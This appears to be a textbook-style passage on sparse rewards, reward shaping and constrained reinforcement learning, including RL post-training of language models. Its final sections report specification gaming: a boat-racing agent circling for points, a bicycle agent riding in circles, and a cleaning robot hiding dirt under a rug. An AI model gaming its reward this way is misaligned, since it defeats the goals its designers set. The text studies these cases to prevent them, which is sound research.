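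Some of the solutions it found threw the object onto the shelf and others set it down gently, and the reward didn't distinguish between them. Better exploration helps an agent learn from a success-only reward, but the agent also finds more ways to earn that reward, including some, such as throwing, that would be unacceptable with a fragile object.

### Treating a failure as a success at something else

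Restarts and archives still depend on reaching the goal at some point. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to learn from attempts that never reach it. The paper gives the example of a hockey player who shoots at a net and misses to the right. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm learns only that the shot failed. But the shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so it contains information about how to hit that spot.

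To use this information, the agent needs a policy that takes both the current state and a goal as inputs. After each episode, the algorithm stores every step with the goal the agent was pursuing and the reward it earned. It then stores the same steps with a different goal and recalculates the rewards as if the agent had been pursuing that goal. In the simplest version, the new goal is the state in which the episode ended, so the second copy always contains a success. The agent trains on both copies, and what it learns about reaching the goals it hit by accident gradually extends to the ones it was given.

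"Hindsight Experience Replay" uses a test task that starts from a random string of $n$ zeros and ones. Each action flips one digit, and the agent receives −1 at every step until the string matches a random target. Suppose the string is 0000, the target is 1011, and the agent flips the second and fourth digits and stops at 0101. Every reward is −1, so the agent learns nothing about how to reach 1011. Hindsight replay relabels the attempt with the target 0101, which makes it a perfect two-step solution. DQN alone solved the task for up to 13 digits (8,192 possible strings), while DQN with hindsight replay solved it for 50 (about a quadrillion). A novelty bonus would not have helped much, because the agent already sees plenty of new strings and there are too many to explore.

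The method also trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck and lift a box to a target position. The only reward was for getting the object to the right place, and the policies worked on a physical robot without further training. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that these sparse rewards worked better than more informative ones. For the lifting task, they first had to make limited use of the restart method, starting half the episodes from a recorded state in which the gripper already held the box. They later found that this was unnecessary if the target was sometimes on the table.

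Hindsight replay assumes that the task has many possible goals, that a program can compute the reward for any of them, and that changing the goal doesn't change how the world responds to an action. The learning algorithm must also be off-policy, meaning it can learn from actions chosen for some other purpose. Even then, relabelling helps most when the accidental goals resemble the intended one. A robot that slides a puck to the wrong place can still learn something about sliding pucks, whereas relabelling a lost game of Go as a success would reward the program for losing, which does little to help it learn to win.

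### Language models with one reward at the end

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For reinforcement learning, each token is an action and the complete answer is an episode. On mathematics and programming problems, the model often gets a verifiable reward, which is 1 if the final answer passes a fixed program's check and 0 otherwise. The model has already learned from a great deal of text, so it doesn't start from random behaviour and may well solve a problem on the first attempt. On problems it never solves, it faces the same obstacle as an agent on the cliff.

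A popular training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), makes the obstacle easy to see. For each problem the model writes a group of answers, and the program compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, gives the usual formula for the advantage of answer $i$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

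Here $r_i$ is the answer's reward, $\bar{r}$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Training makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and those in answers with a negative advantage less likely. If four answers earn 1, 0, 0 and 1, the average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. If all four earn 0, every $r_i - \bar{r}$ is 0, and so is $\sigma$. Programs add a small constant to $\sigma$ to avoid dividing by zero, so every advantage is 0. The model then learns nothing from that problem in that round, even if some of the answers were nearly correct.

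The same happens when every answer is right, but then there is less left to learn. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ and each group has 8 answers, the share of groups with no signal is $(1-p)^8 + p^8$.

| Chance of solving the problem | Groups of 8 with no signal |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.2% |
| 1% | 92.3% |
| 10% | 43.0% |
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 43.0% |
| 99% | 92.3% |

If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, it needs to generate 69 answers to have an even chance of at least one success. To save computation, many training programs discard problems on which all answers earn the same reward, so the model doesn't learn to solve the hardest ones.

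The success rate falls exponentially with the length of the problem, as in the cliff example. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 50 steps in a row about once in 194 attempts, and 100 steps about once in 38,000. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for problems with $n$ parts, each of which the model solves with probability $p$ once it has solved the parts it depends on. The signal-to-noise ratio of each update shrinks in proportion to $p^{n/2}$, because the reward has a mean of $p^n$ and, when success is rare, a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{p^n}$. To keep the same precision, the number of attempts has to grow like $1/p^n$.

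### How often the signal disappears in practice

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested how much the starting success rate matters. They rewarded several Qwen models only for producing one film quotation in full, and measured how often each model produced it before and after training.

| Model | Before training | After training |
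|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The largest model learned nothing because it never produced the quotation by chance. Clay and colleagues then taught it the quotation from examples, which raised its starting rate to 42.8%, and the same training brought it to 100%, so the model's size was evidently not the obstacle. Reciting a quotation is an artificial task, but it let the researchers measure and set the starting rate.

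On a more ordinary task, Singh, Sredharan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, with about a billion parameters, on 200 programming problems from the MBPP benchmark in *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback*. The model wrote answers in groups of four. Over training, 83% of answers earned zero reward, and 74% of groups gave the model no signal to learn from. The reward stayed near zero for about the first 600 steps.

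If every answer had the same 17% chance of being right, only about 47% of groups would have had four equal rewards. The actual share was much higher, so the successes must have been concentrated on certain problems or in certain periods of training, while many groups had none. The average reward doesn't show this, so Verma recommends recording the share of groups with equal rewards from the first step.

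A model can still learn when a high share of its training steps show zero reward. Verma describes training a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, where 70% of steps showed zero reward. The model was learning steadily from the remaining steps, but the run looked so broken that Verma decided to stop it.

Another of Verma's runs did stall. A model with 14 billion parameters had to repair real faults in software projects, using about 280 tasks from the SWE-bench benchmark, and at first earned a reward only if the project's tests passed. Within about 30 steps, its answers shrank to around four tokens. After five rounds of changes, training was stable up to step 146, but only about 5% of attempts passed any test, and the model could repair no more faults than before. The later versions also gave small rewards for activity such as running commands, so this is not a pure case of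 a sparse reward. Verma mainly blames the rarity of success, but also lists the small number of tasks, the model's limits and the difficulty of telling which of about ten turns had mattered. It is therefore unclear how much a richer reward alone would have helped.

### Helping a language model to its first success

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, first tried the obvious remedies on mathematics problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed 128 times in a row. A bonus for less predictable token choices, the nearest equivalent of a novelty bonus, made the model's output increasingly random without making more problems solvable. Rewarding the model for at least one success among several attempts didn't help either, since that reward is also zero when all attempts fail. Adding easier problems, in the hope that skills would carry over, hurt learning on the hard ones, because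 the model kept improving on what it could already do at the expense of the rest. Training on 256 hard problems alone raised the success rate on them from 0.57% to 13.55%, but with 256 easier ones mixed in it reached only 8.22%.

(The starting rate of 0.57% is above zero because a problem that defeats a model 128 times can still yield on a later attempt. This is also why ordinary training got anywhere on these problems.)

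Qu and colleagues' method, privileged on-policy exploration (POPE), resembles the restart method. For each hard problem, they take a solution from a person or another reliable source and look for the shortest opening passage that lets the model finish correctly at least once. Half the training problems then include this passage and an instruction to build on it, and half don't. The reward is still 1 for a correct final answer. Salimans and Chen move the starting point back in stages, whereas Qu and colleagues rely on the model to apply what it learns with the passage to problems without it.

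POPE modestly raised the success rate on the hard problems without help, from 13.55% with ordinary training to 15.50%. The gain was larger when the model had 16 attempts at each problem, from 32.9% to 42.5%. It was largest when the training set also contained a thousand easier problems, as a realistic one might. In that setting, ordinary training reached 2.24% on a single attempt and POPE reached 13.98%. Training the model to imitate the same solutions did much worse, at 2.00%, which suggests that the solutions are more useful as starting points than as text to copy.

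Qu and colleagues think the skill carries over because the model often goes back over the given passage while it reasons, so it practises on states it could also reach by itself. They tested this by telling the model not to repeat or refer to the passage. It then solved more problems with the passage and fewer without it, as their explanation predicts.

Fu and colleagues also give credit for partial progress. Their method, progressive point matching, uses another language model to break a reference solution into a list of intermediate results. During training, a judge model reads the answer in four pieces and counts how many of these results the answer has reached by the end of each piece. The reward for a piece is the increase in the count. An answer that reaches the correct result by another route gets credit for the whole list, so an incomplete answer can never outscore a complete one.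 Fu and colleagues prove that this reward has the same optimal policies as a reward for success alone, provided some policy can reach the correct answer with certainty.

The comparison used 382 problems that the model had failed in all 16 attempts but could sometimes solve after reading ten paragraphs of a solution. Training limited answers to about 4,000 tokens, a length at which the untrained model never succeeded, and the test allowed about 16,000.

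| Training method | Solved on one attempt | Solved within eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| GRPO, reward for success only | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| POPE | 1.2% | 6.3% |
| progressive point matching | 3.5% | 14.8% |

The comparison may be a little unfair to POPE. Fu and colleagues gave it one paragraph of each solution, although they had selected problems that were solvable with ten paragraphs, and the original POPE method searches for a passage long enough to produce a success. The result for GRPO is clearer, because it had no successes to learn from.

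Partial credit matters less when success is common. On artificial arithmetic problems with 8 operations, a small model reached 68% when rewarded only for success, slightly more than the 65% it reached with progressive point matching. With 16 operations, the figures were 8% and 42%, and with 24 they were 9% and 19%. Clay and colleagues found a similarly large effect on a single competition problem. Training on the final answer alone led to a success rate of 10.2%, while adding credit for five intermediate steps raised it to 92.2%. They wrote those steps specifically for that problem, so the result shows what an accurate, detailed reward can do but gives little evidence of how easy it would be to write one for thousands of problems.

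The guarantee that partial credit leaves the optimal policies unchanged also fails when the length limit is too short for the model to finish. No policy can then reach the answer, so the best policy is to collect as many intermediate results as possible. In training with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, just enough to finish, the model tended to guess an answer early and stop reasoning. On the longer test, it did no better within eight attempts than the model trained with half that limit.

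## Adding intermediate rewards and choosing their weights

An agent that never reaches the goal can still learn something if the designer rewards it for getting closer. Unlike Fu and colleagues' partial credit for mathematics problems, most intermediate rewards come without a proof that they leave the optimal policies unchanged. A designer picks some sign of progress, attaches a number to it, trains the agent and looks at what happens. In symbols, reward shaping replaces the original reward $R$ with

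$$R' = R + F$$

where $F$ is the extra reward for a step. The agent trains on $R'$, and the designer hopes that the policy it learns is also good under $R$.

### When circling pays better than finishing

In a hypothetical racing game, finishing gives a reward of 10 and ends the run. To help the agent reach the finish, the designer places bonuses along the course, but some of them lie on a loop that takes ten steps and gives 3 per lap. If a run lasts at most 200 steps, an agent that circles the whole time gets 20 × 3 = 60, compared with 10 for driving to the finish.

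A smaller bonus doesn't solve the problem. At 0.4 per lap, 20 laps earn only 8, which is less than the 10 for finishing. But if the finish is ten steps from the loop, the agent can circle 19 times and finish at the last moment, for a total of 7.6 + 10 = 17.6. Without discounting, any bonus that the agent can collect repeatedly rewards it for delaying the finish.

Discounting helps only if it is strong enough. Suppose there is no time limit, each lap gives its reward of 3 on the last step, and the finish is again ten steps away. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, finishing at once is worth $10\gamma^9$ and circling forever is worth $3\gamma^9/(1-\gamma^{10})$. Circling is better when $\gamma^{10} > 0.7$, or when $\gamma$ is above about 0.965. Circling is worth about three times as much as finishing at $\gamma = 0.99$, but only about three quarters as much at $\gamma = 0.95$. The same bonus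 can therefore be harmless or make circling better than finishing, depending on a discount factor that the designer may have chosen for other reasons.

In the best-known real case, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal (*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, 1998). The goal was 1,000 metres from the start, according to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024). In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

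Suppose the bicycle earns one point for each metre it moves closer to the goal and loses none for moving away. If it rides in a circle with a radius of 30 metres, it gets about 60 metres closer during one half of each lap and moves the same distance away during the other half. After 17 laps it has earned about 1,020 points, more than the 1,000 it would earn by riding all the way to the goal, and it can keep circling to earn more.

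Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduce the bicycle problem to a line of four positions with the goal at the right-hand end. Each move gives a reward of −1, each move to the right adds a bonus of 3, and reaching the goal adds 100. Riding straight to the goal earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106. Moving right and then back left earns 2 − 1 = 1, so without discounting, an agent can exceed any fixed goal reward by shuttling back and forth for long enough.

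Designers gave a robot soccer player a bonus for touching the ball, which seems sensible because a player usually has to reach the ball before it can score. The robot learned to stay next to the ball and touch it as often as possible. If a goal were worth 1 and a touch 0.1, eleven touches would be worth more than a goal.

### A bonus that cancels out around a loop

The bicycle earned a reward for moving forward and paid nothing for going back. In a paper that Klassen's slides explain, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to charge for the way back so that the bonus never changes which policy is best. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which might be minus the distance to the goal. The extra reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is then

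$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The theorem is that a policy is optimal for $R + F$ exactly when it is optimal for $R$. This holds in any environment and for any potential that is zero wherever an episode ends.

The proof takes only a few lines. Suppose a run passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$. The extra rewards contribute to the return

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}\big(\gamma\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_{T-1})\big)$$

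The first bracket contains $+\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and the second contributes $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$, so these cancel. The same happens to every potential between the first and the last, and the whole sum collapses to

$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the run ends in a state with zero potential, the first term vanishes. If the run never ends, the first term shrinks towards zero as long as $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Either way, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's expected return from a given start therefore changes by the same amount, so the policies stay in the same order. As Klassen points out, this means nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal too.

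In the racing game without discounting, the designer could make the potential rise from 0 to 3 around the loop. The agent still earns 3 on the way round, but it loses 3 on the step back to the start of the loop. Twenty laps now earn nothing in total, and finishing still earns 10. In Klassen's version of the bicycle task, the positions have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9. The agent still earns 2 for a move to the right, but it now loses 4 for a move to the left instead of 1. Moving right and then back loses 2 in total, as it did before anyone added a bonus.

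The corridor robot shows how this works with discounting. Rewarding each step to the right made it pace between squares 3 and 4 for ever. Suppose the owner keeps the original reward of 1 for docking, gives squares 2, 3 and 4 the potentials 1, 2 and 3, and gives the dock and the stairs a potential of 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a start on square 2, the returns are:

| Policy | Original reward | Shaping | Total |
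|---|---|---|---|
| straight to the dock | 0.81 | −1 | −0.19 |
| one step left, onto the stairs | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| pace between squares 3 and 4 for ever | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Docking is again the best policy. The first two steps to the right earn 0.8 and 0.7, and the step onto the dock earns 1 − 3 = −2. This last reward is negative even though the robot has succeeded, because the −3 takes back credit that the robot received earlier.

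The condition on end states is easy to overlook. If the owner forgot it and gave the stairs a potential of 2, falling would return 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8, more than docking would. A time limit can cause the same problem, because if a run stops in a state with a high potential, the agent keeps the added reward for getting there.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the whole reward, adding a difference of potentials is the only change guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies without further assumptions about the environment. Other bonuses can work in particular environments. The penalty for distance from the dock gave the right policy in a corridor of five squares but the wrong one in a corridor of six. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem by working out the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies.

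### What the theorem leaves open

A potential can leave the best policy unchanged without helping the agent learn it. If the potential is the same in every state, the extra reward is a constant and gives the agent no guidance. If it is highest next to the stairs, docking is still the best policy, but the robot will spend its early training heading the wrong way.

The ideal potential of a state is the highest expected return the agent can get from it. Klassen notes that with this potential, every state has an optimal value of zero under the shaped reward, which makes learning easy because the agent only has to look one step ahead to find the best action. But a designer who knew these values would have little need to train an agent, so in practice the potential is an estimate.

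In one of Ng and colleagues' test worlds, an agent crosses a grid, each step costs 1, and a move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. They estimated the value of a state as minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, so a square eight steps away has a potential of −10. In another, the agent has to pick up four flags in order before going to the goal. If the whole trip takes about $t$ steps and the agent has picked up $n$ flags, their rough estimate is

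$$\Phi = -\frac{5 - n - 0.5}{5}\,t$$

With $t = 50$, the potential starts at −45 and rises by 10 with each flag. Ng and colleagues report that potentials like this can substantially reduce learning time.

Experiments on small grids may overstate how much potential-based shaping helps. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared it with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot and found that it sped up learning only marginally. However, the potential-based rewards were much less sensitive to scaling, which helps a designer who has to guess how large each term should be.

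For simple agents that keep a table of value estimates, adding a potential-based reward is equivalent to adding the potential to the initial estimates. Sutton and Barto advise putting hints in those initial estimates. Either way, the hint gives the agent a head start, and experience gradually corrects any errors in it.

The theorem also applies only to optimal policies, which agents rarely train long enough to find. Two reward functions with the same optimal policies can produce very different behaviour when training ends. Shaping also preserves mistakes in the original reward, because it leaves the optimal policies unchanged. A coffee robot whose reward ignores broken decorations will still break them with shaping, and may learn to do so with less training.

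### A robot arm that did better without shaping

The robot arm in the work on hindsight replay learned from a reward that changed only when the object was at its target. Andrychowicz and colleagues also tried training it on distance-based rewards of the form

$$r = \lambda\,d^{\,p} - d'^{\,p}$$

where $d$ and $d'$ are the object's distances from the target before and after the action. With $\lambda = 0$, the arm loses reward at every step for the distance that remains. With $\lambda = 1$, it earns reward for reducing the distance and loses reward for increasing it. None of these rewards enabled the arm to push, slide or lift the object successfully, with or without hindsight replay. Rescaling the distances, capping large ones and rewarding the gripper for approaching the object didn't help either.

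The version with $\lambda = 1$ looks like potential-based shaping, but it replaced the success reward instead of adding to it. Its potential is $\Phi = -d^{\,p}$, and a little algebra with the experiment's discount factor of 0.98 gives

$$d^{\,p} - d'^{\,p} = \big(0.98\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big) - 0.02\,d'^{\,p}$$

Removing the bracket leaves a small penalty for distance and does not change which policies are optimal. The theorem does not connect either version to the original success condition.

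Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failure. One is that the reward was based on distance, while success in pushing and lifting meant getting the object within 7 centimetres of the target. Suppose one policy always leaves the box 8 centimetres away, while another puts it exactly on the target half the time and 15 centimetres away the other half. The average squared distance is 64 for the first policy and 112.5 for the second, so a reward based on squared distance favours the first, even though it never succeeds.

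The other reason is that an untrained arm pushes the box the wrong way about as often as the right way, and the shaped reward penalises every wrong push. In some of the experiments, the arm learned not to touch the box at all.

These results are weaker evidence against shaping than they may seem. The sparse reward also failed on all three tasks without hindsight replay, so the success came from combining the two. In addition, the shaped rewards were simple. Andrychowicz and colleagues point out that successful work on hard manipulation tasks without demonstrations usually relied on more complicated formulas, such as one with five carefully weighted terms for stacking bricks. They add that designing a good shaped reward takes a lot of knowledge about the task and may in some cases be little easier than programming the behaviour directly.

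### Searching for weights

A reward formula with several terms needs a weight for each, and finding a good combination gets harder with every term. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how quickly the difficulty grows. The agent had to steer a simulated character to a goal while meeting extra requirements like those a video game designer might set. The character had to look at a marker 90% of the time, stay out of lava 99% of the time, and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. The agent received a fixed penalty for each step on which it broke a requirement. Roy tried every combination of seven sizes for each penalty, from a tenth of the main reward's scale to ten times that scale.

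| Requirements | Combinations tried | Combinations that met the requirements and did the task well |
|---|---|---|
| marker | 7 | several |
| marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

The agent ignored the requirements when the penalties were too small and neglected the goal when they were too large. Better weights may exist between the values Roy tried, but a designer who adjusts weights by hand will usually try far fewer than 343 combinations.

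Most people nevertheless adjust rewards by hand. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% said they had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. They then examined how trial and error affects the rewards.

### Rewards that suit only one learner

Booth and colleagues used a small test world called Hungry Thirsty, in which an agent moves around a grid with food in one corner, water in another, and walls in between. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can't eat while it is thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks. A run lasts 200 steps, and the true objective is to spend as many of them as possible without hunger.

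A reward function for this world assigns a number to each combination of hunger and thirst: hungry and thirsty, hungry but not thirsty, fed but thirsty, and fed and not thirsty. The reward [0, 0, 1, 1], in that order, matches the true objective exactly. Other choices can speed up learning, for example by giving some credit for quenching thirst.

The researchers generated 5,196 reward functions, leaving out obviously wrong ones, and trained agents on each with Q-learning, a standard algorithm. They scored each function by how many steps its agents spent without hunger over all of training, so fast learning counted as well as good final behaviour. Then they changed one training setting, repeated the experiment and compared how the functions ranked each time.

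| Settings compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.07 |
| discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 0.04 |
| discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.12 |
| learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 |

The measure is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. At 0.07, the two settings rank two rewards in the same order only about 54% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

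Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. Booth and colleagues tested four learning algorithms with 107 hand-written reward functions, all of them correct in easy layouts. Correlations were between −0.08 and 0.13 for five of the six pairs of algorithms, and 0.25 for the sixth, PPO and A2C. The best reward for both PPO and A2C was the plain [0, 0, 1, 1].

Some of this disorder is probably noise, because the rankings are based on only ten runs per reward and many of the rewards may be about equally good. With the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], the algorithms DDQN and A2C at first scored 232,055 and 107. The researchers had chosen this reward because the gap was so large. When they ran it 30 more times, the gap narrowed but was still large, with averages of about 139,000 and 15,000. With [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], a thousand further runs of Q-learning gave averages of about 94,000 at a discount factor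 of 0.8 and 13,000 at 0.99.

Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with models that fit their training data but fail on new data. Overfitting makes comparisons between algorithms unreliable. If a researcher has tuned the reward for one algorithm, another may do worse only because the reward doesn't suit it. Booth and colleagues recommend writing two reward functions, one to define the problem and measure success, and another to use as a training setting that may differ for each algorithm.

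### How thirty experts wrote a reward

The same researchers then watched 30 people design a reward for Hungry Thirsty. Most were doctoral students, and all had studied reinforcement learning in depth or used it in research. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings, with a $10 bonus for the ten best agents. The first 12 participants struggled on a 6 × 6 grid, so the researchers gave the other 18 a 4 × 4 grid.

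All the available algorithms could learn from the plain reward [0, 0, 1, 1], but 97% of the participants shaped the reward. They tried 4.1 different reward functions on average.

In the end, 53% of participants submitted a reward that failed to encode the task, meaning that in at least one layout the optimal policy under their reward did worse on the true objective than the one under the plain reward. Most of these failures came from the harder layouts. 83% of the rewards were correct when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% were when they were in opposite corners. The food and water moved to new corners each time a participant trained a new agent, so a participant might never have seen the layout in which their reward failed.

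Overfitting was common too. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct in easy layouts, 15 (68%) had earlier tried a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant replaced [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which scored 138,092 with DDQN, with [−5, 15, 5, 100], which scored 1,031. Because the test used standard algorithms and settings instead of each participant's own, it shows that the final rewards were fragile, but not that the participants had chosen badly for their own agents.

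The participants spoke aloud as they worked, and 83% of them described ranking the four conditions from best to worst. One participant, P25, reasoned that being fed and not thirsty was best, being hungry and thirsty was worst, and quenching thirst was better than satisfying hunger. P25's reward was [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0].

| Condition | P25's reward per step | True score per step |
|---|---|---|
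| hungry and thirsty | −1.0 | 0 |
| hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 | 0 |
| fed, thirsty | −0.35 | 1 |
| fed, not thirsty | 1.0 | 1 |

The optimal policy is to stand at the water and drink for ever, even though the rewards seem reasonable as a ranking. In the hardest 4 × 4 layout, for example, the food is nine steps from the water. If the agent sets out for the food and becomes thirsty again after ten steps, which is the average, it earns 3 in total for the ten steps when it is hungry but not thirsty. It then gets −0.35 for the one step when it has just eaten but is thirsty, and −9 in total for the nine steps back, when it is both hungry and thirsty. The trip takes 20 steps and earns −6.35, while 20 steps of drinking earn up to 6. Thirst comes at random, so some trips go better, but fetching food still earns roughly −0.1 per step on average. An agent that only drinks never eats, so its true score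 is zero.

P25 had judged each condition by itself, but the agent maximises total reward. A modest reward that it can collect 200 times is worth more than a large one that it must incur penalties to reach. Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards add up. One of them, P23, warned that an agent rewarded for quenching its thirst "would rather accumulate positive rewards at the water" than look for food. But P23's own submission, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], had this fault when food and water were in opposite corners.

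P25's four numbers would have done almost no harm as potentials. A potential is supposed to express how good it is to be in a state, which is what most participants were judging. If P25 had added differences between these numbers to the plain reward of 1 for each step without hunger, the undiscounted total for a run would have changed by at most 2 points, however long the agent stayed at the water.

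Hungry Thirsty is only one small environment, with a true objective that can be written in one line. Booth and colleagues note that in many real tasks it is hard to specify such a measure at all. They could identify the faulty rewards because they had the true objective to compare them with, but a designer working on a real robot usually doesn't.

### Setting limits instead of weights

For requirements such as staying out of lava, a designer may find it easier to say how often a lapse is acceptable than how many points it should cost. Roy's thesis develops a method based on this idea. The agent maximises its main reward subject to a limit on each kind of lapse:

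$$\text{maximise } J_R \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_k \le d_k \ \text{ for each requirement } k$$

Here $J_R$ is the expected return from the main reward, $J_k$ is the share of steps on which the agent breaks requirement $k$, and $d_k$ is the largest share the designer will accept. The cap on collisions discussed earlier fits this form, though no single-number reward can express it exactly.

The algorithm still uses weights, but it sets them itself. At any moment the agent trains on the main reward minus a penalty $\lambda_k$ for each lapse of type $k$, and the program keeps adjusting the penalty:

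$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_k - d_k)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. If the limit for lava is 1% and the agent spends 5% of its time there, the penalty rises a little with every update until the agent stays within the limit. If the agent is comfortably within the limit, the penalty falls and the main reward regains influence.

This update can make the penalty too large when the agent takes a long time to discover how to meet a requirement. When Roy tested it with an impossible requirement, never to touch the ground, the penalty kept growing until learning collapsed. Roy therefore rescaled the penalties and the weight on the main reward so that they always add up to 1.

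With this change, agents learned the navigation task under each of five requirements separately. With all five at once, they settled on a trivial behaviour that met the requirements but failed the task completely. Roy fixed this by adding success to the list of requirements: the agent had to reach its goal in 99% of episodes. The agents then violated some requirements early in training while they learned to reach the goal, and met the others later. They learned even faster when the penalty for missing the success target also increased the weight on the main reward, which included credit for getting closer to the goal. The method also worked with four requirements in a larger world with uneven ground and buildings, after up to 50 million steps of training.

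The designer still has to choose the limits, and anything left off the list has no limit. A 1% limit also counts all time in the lava equally. Limits on rare events are much harder to check than limits on frequent ones. Verifying a limit of one serious crash in a million trips would take many millions of trips.

A related method can discourage an agent from cheating. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a robot on a 5 × 5 grid that can either vacuum up dirt and carry it to a bin or cover it with a rug. The written reward comes from a sensor that counts squares that don't look dirty, so hiding dirt earns as much as removing it. The true objective counts only deliveries to the bin. Osei also added a potential-based reward for approaching the nearest dirt or the bin.

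| | Trained on the sensor | Trained with penalties |
|---|---|---|
| squares that don't look dirty (at most 24) | 23 | 23 |
| pieces of dirt delivered (of 4) | 0 | 2 |
| times the robot used the rug | 2 | 0 |

The potential-based reward helped the first agent find its way around, but it couldn't repair a sensor reward that was wrong to begin with.

The second agent lost 2 points each time it covered dirt, and another 2 if the episode ended while it was still carrying some. Osei describes this as constrained reinforcement learning, but the designer set the penalty in advance, and the program doesn't adjust it to meet a limit. Osei proves that a hard limit on cheating would guarantee a minimum number of deliveries for any given sensor score, but leaves testing such a limit to future work.

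The penalty works in this world because it covers every way to cheat. Each piece of dirt that disappears from the sensor's view ends up in the bin, under a rug or still on board the robot. This gives the identity

$$\text{gain on the sensor} = \text{deliveries} + \text{cheats}$$

Subtracting one point per cheat would therefore turn the sensor's reward into the true objective. A designer who can detect every cheat already knows enough to write the right reward, but in most real tasks nobody has a complete list of cheats.

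Osei writes that the second agent neither hid dirt nor abandoned any it had picked up, but the paper's totals for that agent's final run show three pieces picked up, two delivered and one cheat. Since the agent didn't use the rug, it must have finished the run still carrying a piece.

The two agents also differed in more than the penalty. The second trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. Both agents worked on a single layout. The demonstrations seem to have mattered a good deal. In an earlier version, the program gradually overwrote them with the agent's own experience, and performance on the true objective fell back towards that of the agent trained on the sensor alone.

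## How strong optimisers exploit written rewards in games and control tasks

The designer of Osei's cleaning world deliberately included the rug as a loophole. Usually loopholes are unplanned, and the designer discovers them by watching the agent. By 2020, researchers at the AI company DeepMind had collected about 60 cases, and *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) sorts some of them by cause. The cause determines what would have prevented the problem.

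### Scores that usually track the goal

CoastRunners is a boat-racing video game. Most people take the aim to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. OpenAI trained an agent to maximise the score, assuming that an agent that scored highly would also race well.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play a boat-racing game. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, arriving each time just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It never finished the race, but it scored on average 20% more than human players. People who play the game want to finish, so they hit targets on the way round and their scores roughly reflect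 how well they raced. The agent's score did not reflect this because it was rewarded for hitting targets, not for finishing.

Accounts of this case differ on where the reward came from. OpenAI describes it as the game's own score, while Krakovna and colleagues describe it as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. The remedy depends on which is right. If the targets were a bonus on top of a reward for finishing, replacing it with a potential-based bonus would make finishing the best policy again. If the score was the whole reward, somebody would have to write a reward for finishing. OpenAI's account is first-hand, so the score was probably the whole reward, although the game's makers may have meant the targets as encouragement for human players.

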